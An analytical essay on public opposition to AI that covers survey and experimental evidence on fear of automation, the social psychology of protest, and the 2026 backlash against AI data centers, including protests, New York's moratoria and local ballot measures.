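Public support for a technology can rise sharply even if most of its opponents never change their minds. Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 already accept AI doing a certain job, 25 would accept it if AI did the job better and more cheaply, and 30 would never accept it. Most of the 55 current opponents will not change their minds. But if AI does become better and cheaper at the job, support rises from 45 to 70 percent, turning majority opposition to automating the job into majority support.

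The studies also asked about different uses of AI. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues chose art, romance, legal work and chatbots, while Friis and Riley covered the whole labor market, including many clerical and technical jobs that few people think of in moral terms. Both studies found strong objections to AI taking over close relationships or legal judgments.

If AI keeps improving, opponents who doubt its performance should drop out, and moral objectors will make up a growing share of those who remain. The opposition would then be smaller but harder to satisfy.

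### From conviction to protest

If the 45 percent figure for GM food was right, roughly 100 million American adults in 2013 wanted to ban it regardless of its benefits. Yet the United States never had a movement against it as large as Europe's. In 2014, barely a third of Colorado voters supported even a labeling requirement. Colorado's voters are not a representative sample of the country, but a label is a much milder demand than a ban. Some people who would have told researchers they wanted a ban whatever the risks and benefits may have voted against labels because they feared higher grocery prices.

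Absolutists were most common in France and least common in the United States, which fits the history of protest in the three countries surveyed. But more than half of Americans gave the absolutist answer in the later survey, so the countries differed much less in conviction than in protest. Europe's campaigners could also draw on anger over unlabeled soy and put pressure on nervous supermarkets. The surveys came long after those campaigns began, so the campaigns may have produced much of the conviction, as joining the movement did for many of the anti-abortion activists Munson interviewed.

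Inbar and colleagues found that absolutists were more willing than other opponents to engage in activism, which gives some support to the idea that moral conviction helps with the free-rider problem. But willingness is only one condition for taking part. Near Three Mile Island, most opponents of the restart stayed out of the campaign, some because they knew of no group to join. A survey of attitudes can't show whether someone lives near an active group or has a friend who will invite them to a meeting.

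Questions about whether AI is immoral also miss people who might protest for other reasons. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still fight a data center because of its noise or effect on electricity bills.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues went back to the people they had surveyed to see who used AI. If they went back again to ask whether those people had since signed a petition, gone to a meeting or joined a march, and whether anyone had invited them to, they could estimate how much moral conviction adds to turnout among people with the same chance to take part.

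## Experiments and election data on fear of losing work to machines

Knowing that someone objects to a technology does not show what would get them to act. Experiments can help: researchers tell randomly chosen participants that machines will take jobs, then compare their answers with those of people who read something else. Researchers can also compare election results between districts where companies installed many robots and districts where they installed far fewer. Most of this research concerns livelihood grievances.

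### Four reasons to join

Psychologists' most widely applied model of protest is the social identity model of collective action, according to *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (2026). *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) tested the model with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 182 samples. In this model, people are more likely to protest if they believe their group suffers an injustice, think the group can change this by acting together, and identify with the group. For example, a nurse who thinks of herself mainly as a nurse is more willing to act for nurses. She is also more likely to take unfair treatment of nurses personally and to feel strong as one of many.

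The correlations with collective action were 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for belief in the group's power (which psychologists call efficacy) and 0.38 for identity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a factor can account for. For a sense of injustice, that is about 12 percent of the differences in support for protest or participation in it.

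Anger and resentment correlated more strongly with action (0.49) than the judgment that something is unfair did (0.34). Perceived injustice also predicted action better when a group's disadvantage came from a particular event or decision (0.41) than when it was a lasting feature of society (0.28), which fits Walsh's idea of suddenly imposed grievances.

Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people. They added a fourth motive, moral conviction (the belief that an issue is a matter of right and wrong), which was about as strong a predictor as the other three.

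Feeling a duty to act may matter more for protest than believing that something is wrong. *The Importance of Protesters' Morals* (2018) measured both and found that a sense of obligation predicted the intention to protest, while moral conviction did not. The "no matter what" question about GM food measures conviction but not duty. People who wanted a ban may not have felt obliged to campaign for one, which may be one reason so few of them did.

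### Intentions and behavior

Most of these correlations describe what people say they would do. The online supplement to the 2021 article separates measures of behavior from measures of intentions and attitudes:

| Motive | Correlation with intentions or attitudes | Number of estimates | Correlation with behavior | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 210 | 0.30 | 72 |
| Injustice | 0.39 | 226 | 0.25 | 49 |
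| Efficacy | 0.40 | 183 | 0.24 | 48 |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 73 | 0.36 | 10 |

About four-fifths of the estimates concern intentions or attitudes. For three of the four motives, the relationship with behavior is much weaker. Injustice accounts for about 15 percent of the differences in what people intend and 6 percent of the differences in what they do.

If the figures are right, moral conviction is the exception, weakening less than other grievances between opinion and action. That would help explain why some moral movements last so long. But the behavioral figure comes from only ten estimates, and the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.24, in which case moral conviction would weaken as much as the other motives. It also predicted violent action poorly, with a correlation of 0.19, so it may help explain marches better than machine-breaking.

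"Behavior" is defined broadly here and includes signing a petition and people's own reports of past actions. Going on a march may make people angrier and closer to the other marchers, so part of the correlation may reflect the effect of protest on these feelings. In the 2008 meta-analysis, studies that could separate cause from effect found correlations for injustice and efficacy about as large as those in the other studies. However, such studies supplied only 30 of the 820 estimates in the 2021 data.

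Many more people say they might protest than do so in any one year. *Social movements and collective behavior* (Da Costa, Páez and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 30 percent of people in the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, said they might take part in actions such as demonstrations, strikes or boycotts. Between 12.5 and 15 percent had been to a peaceful demonstration in the past year.

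### A politician's message about AI and jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both an intention and a real action. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 read no message. The others read one of three short statements by an invented politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

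The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one politician's statement.

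In the group that read no message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce employment and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Forty-five percent were willing to sign a petition, with 17 percent choosing the pessimistic one, 16 percent the balanced one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The table shows the change each message produced, in percentage points. Chance could easily explain the figures in parentheses.

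| Message | Wants politicians to intervene | Would sign any petition | Would sign the pessimistic petition | Would sign the optimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 | (−1.3) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | (−1.4) | −3.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | (+0.8) | (+0.9) | (−0.9) |

The pessimistic message clearly changed opinion. It also raised by 12 percentage points the share of people who mentioned job losses when explaining their view. But it did not measurably increase the number willing to sign anything.

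At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to sign the petition they had chosen. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample had said they would sign, but about 3 percent did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes. Some people may have forgotten or grown tired by the end, because the polling company did not allow the link to appear beside the question. Still, signing an online petition takes less effort than most political acts, and participants did not have to find the petition themselves.

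The pessimistic petition received 36 percent of the signatures, so only about 1 percent of participants publicly supported it. Battiston and colleagues calculate that a 3 percent signing rate would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. However, that would require showing the petitions to every American adult.

### Does politicizing AI reduce mobilization?

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to mobilize. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced messages but not for the pessimistic one, which an opposition movement would use. The estimated effect of the pessimistic message is a 0.8-point increase, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3, so the experiment rules out a large effect in either direction but not a modest one.

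Willingness to sign was also 3.8 points higher after the pessimistic message than after the optimistic one, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of this size. What politicians say about AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they talk about it.

The total number of people willing to sign a petition is a poor measure of opposition because it includes people who wanted to promote AI. The balanced message reduced that total mainly by making people less willing to sign the optimistic petition. Only the optimistic message clearly reduced support for the pessimistic petition.

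The conclusion is more plausible for a debate in which voters hear every side. If they heard the three messages equally often and the combined effect were the average of the three, willingness to sign would fall by about 2 points. But no participant heard two politicians argue. Open conflict between parties may make people angrier and more attached to their own side, both of which encourage action according to the psychological model.

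The messages also did not change how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology, so the experiment tested concern about the economy in general more than personal fear.

### Unions, taxes and trust in democracy

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their own job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35 percent. Golin and Rauh then told randomly chosen participants the average risk that others in their occupation had reported in a 2020 survey. This was bad news for people who had guessed a lower figure and good news for those who had guessed a higher one.

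Workers who received bad news said they were more likely to join a union to protect their jobs, and they wanted more redistribution. Those who learned of a risk at least 50 percentage points above their own guess raised their preferred income tax rate by 4 points and roughly doubled the basic income they wanted the government to pay everyone. But they did not become more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, and bad news made workers less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election.

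Joining a union comes closer to mobilization than any other response in the study. Unions already exist, so a frightened worker may be able to join one without organizing anything. But Golin and Rauh recorded only intentions, and the petition experiment shows that few people may follow through. A union member may also want severance pay or a say in how the employer uses the machine, without wanting to stop it.

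Fear of job loss can also discourage political activity. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. The belief was mild on average, with a mean answer of 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy Before Job Loss Even Happens*.

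Granulo and colleagues then ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and the others read the opposite. Those who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future developments in AI. The experiments compared the two groups only with each other, so the difference could come from bad news discouraging people, good news encouraging them, or both.

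This result seems to conflict with that of Battiston and colleagues, whose participants were more willing to sign a petition after a pessimistic message than after an optimistic one. One possible reason is that the politician in the pessimistic message promised to protect workers, which gave readers some reason to think that action might work. A forecast of job losses alone may leave people feeling that politics can't help them. This explanation fits the idea of efficacy, but nobody has tested it directly. In a statement from the University of Vienna, the researchers say they did not study the psychological mechanism.

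### Robots and the radical right

Election studies can examine people who faced real competition from machines over several years. They usually estimate each district's exposure by combining its mix of industries before robots spread with the number of robots each industry later installed. A district with many car factories counts as highly exposed because carmakers bought far more robots than most other employers.

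Magistro, Loewen and colleagues summarize the main results in *Automation and AI Research Project*. Two studies found that Western European workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen linked automation to support for Donald Trump in 2016. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election.

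These findings are consistent with the experiment in which bad news made workers less likely to say they would vote. A district can move to the right because frightened workers switch parties or because some former left-wing voters stay home. District results alone can't distinguish the two, but surveys of individual voters show that at least some people in threatened occupations choose the radical right.

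A vote for a radical-right party is also weak evidence of opposition to robots. These parties campaign mainly on immigration and national identity, few have proposed restricting industrial machinery, and their victories have not limited how many robots employers can install.

AI has so far had a different relationship with voting. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. It measures AI adoption by the number of job advertisements that mentioned AI skills, relative to the number of unemployed people. Where this measure rose by one standard deviation, the Democratic vote share was 3.4 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Moderate voters seem to have rewarded the party in power for a strong local economy, and new jobs attracted educated workers who already leaned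 left.

That is a very large effect for an increase equal to about 0.1 percent of vacancies. Antoniades and colleagues accounted for robots, imports and the Covid pandemic, but counties that were hiring AI specialists may have differed from others in ways the study did not account for. The study also linked voting to AI hiring, and a county where AI had replaced thousands of clerks might vote quite differently.

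### Blaming trade and immigration

Workers who lose out to machines often blame something else. The political scientist Nicole Wu found in a survey from the 2016 American election that workers whose jobs were easy to automate were more likely than others to oppose free-trade agreements and to favor limits on immigration.

Experiments can vary the cause of layoffs while keeping the number of jobs lost the same. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik asked Americans to read about layoffs at a factory. Depending on the version, the company had moved production abroad, introduced new technology, lost customers or suffered from bad management. Participants could choose import protection, payments to the workers or no government action. Demand for import protection rose most when the company had moved production abroad.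 It also rose when the cause was new technology, even though tariffs do not stop a factory from buying machines.

Participants could not ask the government to restrict the technology, which may have contributed to this result. Many people choose that option when researchers offer it. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and let them pick up to three policies from a list of ten. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular.

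Borwein and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups based on their answers about prices, profits, wages and jobs. The largest group, at 37.5 percent, expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only companies. Another 33.5 percent expected it to make workers better at their jobs. The first group was more likely than the second to want AI taxed and regulated and to want less immigration, but less likely to support trade barriers.

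Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020, but Canadians who expected this were more likely to have supported the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. Beliefs about ChatGPT can't have caused these votes, because the elections took place before its release. Party loyalty may have influenced people's beliefs about AI, or older economic worries may have influenced both.

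Politicians also influence whom people blame. Borwein and colleagues argue that populist parties avoided discussing automation and blamed the damage it did on trade, offshoring and migrants. An employer who buys a robot may be popular and still employ most of the town, while a foreign competitor has few local defenders. According to Battiston and colleagues, earlier experiments found that promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was immigration or offshoring.

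AI threatens many educated office workers, who tend to be more liberal on immigration than factory workers, so blaming migrants may persuade fewer of them. Borwein and colleagues therefore expect politicians to have more reason to campaign against AI directly. They base this prediction on people's beliefs in 2023, and their survey did not ask anyone to join a campaign.

### Why opinions and votes change more than action

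Fear of losing work changes opinions and votes more readily than it leads people to act against machines. This is partly because voting, as Olson noted, takes little effort, while a campaign against a machine needs someone to start it, a target, and people who will give up their time. These experiments asked few participants to do more than sign a petition.

The fear is also vague. People who read a forecast that AI will eliminate millions of jobs cannot tell from it whose jobs will go, when, or which employer will be responsible. The laborers in the Swing riots, by contrast, had already lost winter work, and the threshing machine was often in a nearby barn. The psychological model predicts that people will act when they are angry about a particular decision, but most survey experiments produce something closer to worry.

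The evidence for the pattern is uneven, however. The petition experiment shows directly that many more people intend to act than do so. The election studies count votes, not protests or strikes over automation, so they cannot establish that workers in districts with many robots did nothing about the robots.

The experiments are also brief, and reading a few paragraphs is a weak substitute for months of news coverage or conversations at work. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on the policies participants wanted. About half said they had been politically active on the subject or would be, but mostly they meant talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

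The European survey that Granulo and colleagues used dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the petition experiment took place in 2024, when party leaders in all three countries seldom mentioned AI. Participants had little reason to connect their answers with a party, a campaign or a group they could join. Voters who have since heard politicians argue about AI may respond differently.

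None of these experiments studied people whose employer had just replaced them with AI. Such workers would be angrier than people reading a forecast, would know whom to blame, and would have former colleagues in the same position. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how much protest large layoffs would cause, though newly laid-off workers may be too busy looking for jobs to organize.

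## Records of the opposition to AI data centers

The experiments on AI and jobs gave people a forecast but no particular company or building to oppose. A planned data center has an address, a developer and usually a council that must vote on it. In 2026, hundreds of American groups campaigned against data centers, and voters in dozens of towns restricted them. This opposition has probably reached more places than any other connected with AI, although most of its crowds have been small.

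### Bills, water, noise and secrecy

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services. AI chips use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so the newest centers are much larger than older ones. At full power, a 50-megawatt center uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. Many centers evaporate water to cool the chips, and their fans and backup generators make noise. The centers also take up land. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 rural acres for data centers (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026).

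Neighbors also fear higher electricity bills. Utilities build power lines and plants to serve data centers and may spread the cost over all their customers. If a center closes early, those customers keep paying for equipment nobody needs. The official monitor of the largest American electricity market, which covers parts of 13 states, attributed billions of dollars in extra charges to data centers. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more sales helped pay for the grid. A data center's effect on its neighbors' bills therefore depends partly on how regulators divide the costs.

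Tax breaks and secrecy add to the anger. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to research that Ruddock (2026) cites in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements and give their plans code names. One such name, "Project Hercules" in Appomattox County, Virginia, appears in a briefing from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security firm 10a Labs. Residents may not learn who wants to build, or how much water the company needs, until shortly before the vote.

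### What opponents tell pollsters

Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly oppose it, according to a Gallup poll (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Asked why, half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About one in five mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise.

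The polling company TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters in October. Lundry reports that their leading concern was higher electricity bills (23 percent), followed by harms from AI (15 percent), strain on the power grid (15 percent) and water use (13 percent). OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably would prefer opposition to be about electricity bills rather than AI. But other polling also suggests that bills matter. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bills.

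The two surveys are hard to combine. Someone who told Gallup that data centers use too much energy could have been thinking of climate change or of their electricity bill. Most of the answers describe an imposed risk or cost. None of the leading answers is a fear of losing work, unless respondents counted job loss among the harms from AI.

The Pew Research Center found that Americans' views of data centers became more negative between January and September, but many people were still unsure or knew little about them (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

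### Counting groups and canceled projects

Using figures from Data Center Watch, Stan (2026) reports in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that the number of opposition groups doubled to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, with groups in 49 states. The number of groups is a poor guide to how many people take part, since a group may be a statewide organization or a few neighbors with a web page.

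Two trackers have counted the projects affected:

| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled after local opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and the third from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Relae used a much narrower definition, so the rows don't show a steady decline. It counted seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Data Center Watch's figures did fall between the first and second quarters of 2026, by 40 percent for projects and almost half for investment.

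"Blocked or delayed" covers both projects that a council has rejected and projects waiting a few months for another hearing. The headline of Stan's article described all 75 projects as blocked. Relae's figures are easier to interpret. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects, and zoning bans stopped four more. Developers withdrew the other five, and it is harder to know whether local opposition was the reason. A company that could not find enough power or money may prefer to blame local opposition, and campaigners have reason to take credit.

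The dollar figures are the least reliable. They total developers' planned spending, including on projects that might never have been built. Developers also look at several sites before choosing one, so a company that loses in one county may build in another. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, and a developer or investor is more likely to buy one if the risk looks large.

Bills and moratoria are easier to count than lost investments. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills about data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that Maine nearly became the first state to adopt a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Seattle became the largest American city with a moratorium.

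### The day of action in July

Organizers counted 142 protests against AI data centers in 42 states on 18 July 2026. Five days later, The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* reported 120 targeted construction projects in 37 states. The two counts may come from different versions of the organizers' list, and neither includes crowd sizes.

HumansFirst, a right-wing nonprofit, organized the protests. Its chair, Amy Kremer, helped lead the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and government spending that began in 2009. She later founded the group that held the permit for Donald Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Four days before the protests, she predicted that data centers would drive a revolt like the Tea Party's.

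Virginia Heffernan of The New Republic went to the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where dozens of people stood in heavy rain outside the borough hall and chanted "We want water, not AI!" Smoke from Canadian wildfires and a flood watch probably kept others at home. Kenilworth is only one site. If the 142 data center protests had drawn an average of 100 people each, the total would have been 14,200. By comparison, the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 drew more than 300,000 people, according to the statistician Nate Silver's tally of local reports.

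The opposition to data centers is therefore the largest street-level opposition connected with AI by number of places, but probably not by number of people. The Hollywood strikes of 2023, which were partly about AI, involved well over 100,000 writers and actors. Single marches against nuclear power in Germany also drew far larger crowds than any reported data center protest.

### New York's two moratoria

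New York was the first state to pause large data centers, and it did so by executive order. The legislature had already approved a moratorium on 4 June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, which was narrower than the bill and took effect immediately. The bill had still not reached her desk on 2 December, when its supporters rallied to ask her to sign it, as reported by Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

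| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status on 2 December 2026 | In force | Passed by the legislature but unsigned |
| Size of center whose permits it pauses | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| Length of the pause | Until the state finishes an environmental review, expected within a year | One year |

The order requires the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permit applications. It doesn't affect permits from local governments or applications the agency had already judged complete. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the bill would add lasting rules on renewable energy, labor standards, public hearings and payments to host communities, some of which would apply to centers as small as one megawatt. A governor can also withdraw an executive order without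 the legislative vote needed to repeal a law. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) refers to the order, although its title could suggest a new law.

Hochul had changed her mind quickly. In May she said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium," but by October she had made the pause a centerpiece of her reelection campaign (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). She cited the scale of the 30 applications then pending. The size of the street protests alone can't have forced the change. One rally for a moratorium at the state capitol drew just over 100 people, but the activists then met with 50 legislative offices (Yonkers Times, *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill*). A group that small can have that much influence when legislators believe that most voters agree with it and an election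 is five or six months away.

### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, and supporters of restrictions won 46. Lundry, who built the tracking website *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026), counted about 260,000 votes, 73 percent of them for restrictions. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The totals depend on whether a tracker includes general planning rules that residents proposed to stop a particular data center, as Lundry's does.

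Opposition was strongest when the question was most direct:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule | 5 | 51% |

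The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87 percent of the vote and set conditions on data centers that seek tax breaks. In Wilmington, about 80 percent of voters overturned the council's rezonings, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where three-quarters of about 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

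These votes are strong evidence of opinion in the places that held them, but weaker evidence of national opinion, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. They also don't show how many people would do more than vote. Lundry's 260,000 votes average about 5,500 per measure, and most of these voters had probably never been to a protest.

Candidates who campaigned against data centers also did well. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising to pause new projects. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after running advertisements that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio." According to Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026), a campaign group run by former Democratic staff found that candidates in 136 federal and gubernatorial races had used paid messages about holding technology companies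 to account.

Heatmap News concluded that data centers probably changed few votes. Poll results differ because the questions differ. In the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced how they voted for Congress, but 90 percent said the same of corruption and 89 percent of the cost of living. In the TrueDot survey, 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue.

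TrueDot also tested the wording of its question. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. Much of the apparent influence therefore came from wording that assumed the positions had mattered.

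*Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (Fox News, 2026) describes an analysis by HumansFirst in which Republican counties with data center projects swung away from the party. But Republicans did badly across much of the country, so an analysis would have to compare these counties with similar ones that had no projects to show that data centers mattered. HumansFirst also gains influence if politicians believe its issue decides elections.

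In a part of southeastern Wyoming where companies are building many data centers, however, several candidates who took a hard line against them lost to more moderate ones (Bleizeffer, 2026, *How did data center skepticism impact elections in southeastern Wyoming?*). This suggests that people can want restrictions on data centers without voting on that basis.

### Who opposes data centers and who wants them

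Opposition crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. In the CBS News exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, as did majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes alliances in local disputes between people who normally vote against each other.

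Opponents of AI data centers have different motives. HumansFirst appeals to conservatives who think that technology companies have too much influence over government. Rural residents don't want industrial buildings on farmland, although some landowners are happy to sell. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, supported New York's bill because of data centers' demand for electricity and water. Mahoney (2026) points out in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organizers had been fighting over pollution and utility costs for years before the elections. In Seattle, the Democratic Socialists of America joined climate activists in the campaign for a moratorium.

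Local people started some of the opposition themselves, without national groups. A campaigner at the Dogwood Alliance, which protects forests in the South, told Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, that the speed and scale of the proposals had caught many organizations "flat-footed." This resembles the two communities near Three Mile Island where people with few earlier ties came together over a shared threat. Existing groups later gave the data center opponents lobbyists, publicity and, in July, a common date for protests.

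Construction unions are among the main supporters of data centers. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, told Inside Climate News that its members have trained for years to build and maintain them. "We want these jobs," he said. He objected only to the pause in New York's bill. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that data centers create few jobs for the money they cost. Both can be right, because a large project can employ many pipefitters and electricians for several years and then need only a small permanent staff.

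A pause on data centers puts construction workers at odds with people who expect AI to take their jobs. It takes work from construction workers now but offers the others only a slight and uncertain delay in the spread of AI. The AFL-CIO includes both the building trades and the screen actors' union, which went on strike partly over AI. Nuclear power divided unions similarly, with most organized workers supporting construction. New York's order is meant to reduce the conflict by directing a state agency to help communities negotiate for union labor, local hiring and standard wages on projects that go ahead.

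Many local governments want data centers for the taxes. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of them, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the industry. A small town with a shrinking budget may see no other way to pay for its schools. But in Ohio, residents of Wilmington and Ashville overturned agreements or zoning changes that their councils had approved. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent of voters said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves.

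Business groups have opposed the restrictions too. The Business Council of New York State called the legislature's bill "expansive and unworkable" and predicted economic damage. Developers may exaggerate the jobs and tax revenue their projects would bring, and opponents may exaggerate the effect on utility bills. Residents have trouble checking either forecast when the contract is secret.

### Opposition to AI or to a kind of building?

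A Dutch campaign shows that very large data centers can provoke opposition without fear of AI. Meta planned to build the country's largest data center on farmland near the town of Zeewolde. The council approved the plan in December 2021, but opponents objected to the loss of farmland and to giving one American company so much of the country's renewable electricity. In February 2022 the Dutch government announced a nine-month halt to most new centers of that size. A local party that opposed the project made large gains in elections the following month, and Meta gave up the plan that summer, before ChatGPT came out in November.

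American polls partly support the interpretation that people object more to data centers' local effects than to AI itself. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 percent to 40 percent on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Someone who wanted to stop AI would have little reason to care where the data centers were. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* likewise attributes the protests to bills and noise, and reports that people's beliefs and party made little difference to their views. But the large gap between Democrats and Republicans in the CBS exit poll suggests that party does matter.

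But 40 percent of those New Jersey voters opposed data centers even nationally, so their objection was not only to having one nearby. In the TrueDot survey, harms from AI tied for second with strain on the grid, ahead of water. Activists in Seattle were already campaigning in the fall of 2025, holding panel discussions about data centers and the AI industry, when no company had publicly announced a large project in the city. News of at least five proposed centers followed in April, and the city adopted its moratorium within about two months.

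Offers of money also test whether people object only to the cost, because a large enough payment should then win most of them over. President Trump promoted a "data center dividend," but it appears to have backfired, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). People may have objections that money doesn't address, such as noise, distrust of technology companies or dislike of AI, or they may not believe they would ever get the money.

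This evidence suggests that most opponents object to a kind of building and its effects, while a substantial minority also object to AI. The two groups can vote for the same moratorium for different reasons. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same building to randomly assigned groups as a data center for AI, a data center for hospital records or an ordinary factory, with identical effects on water, noise and bills. If opposition were equally high for all three, AI would not be the reason.

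Whether concessions could end the campaigns depends on why people oppose data centers. New York's order asks regulators to consider making data centers pay upfront for their effect on the grid, and companies could also use less water or build farther from homes. Such measures could satisfy many people who worry about their bills, but they would not address the objections of people who think the computers should not be running at all.

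## Campaigns against AI by workers, artists, safety groups and churches

Opposition to data centers mixes several grievances, but the grievances behind four other campaigns against AI are easier to identify. Unions fear for their members' jobs, artists object to losing income and to companies copying their work, safety groups fear human extinction, and churches worry about human dignity. All four campaigns grew after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they have mobilized very different numbers of people.

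### Strikes and contracts

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 are probably still the largest collective action connected with AI. About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, joined them in July and struck for 118 days. Both unions wanted better pay from streaming services at least as much as they wanted rules on AI, so the strikers were not all necessarily opponents of the technology.

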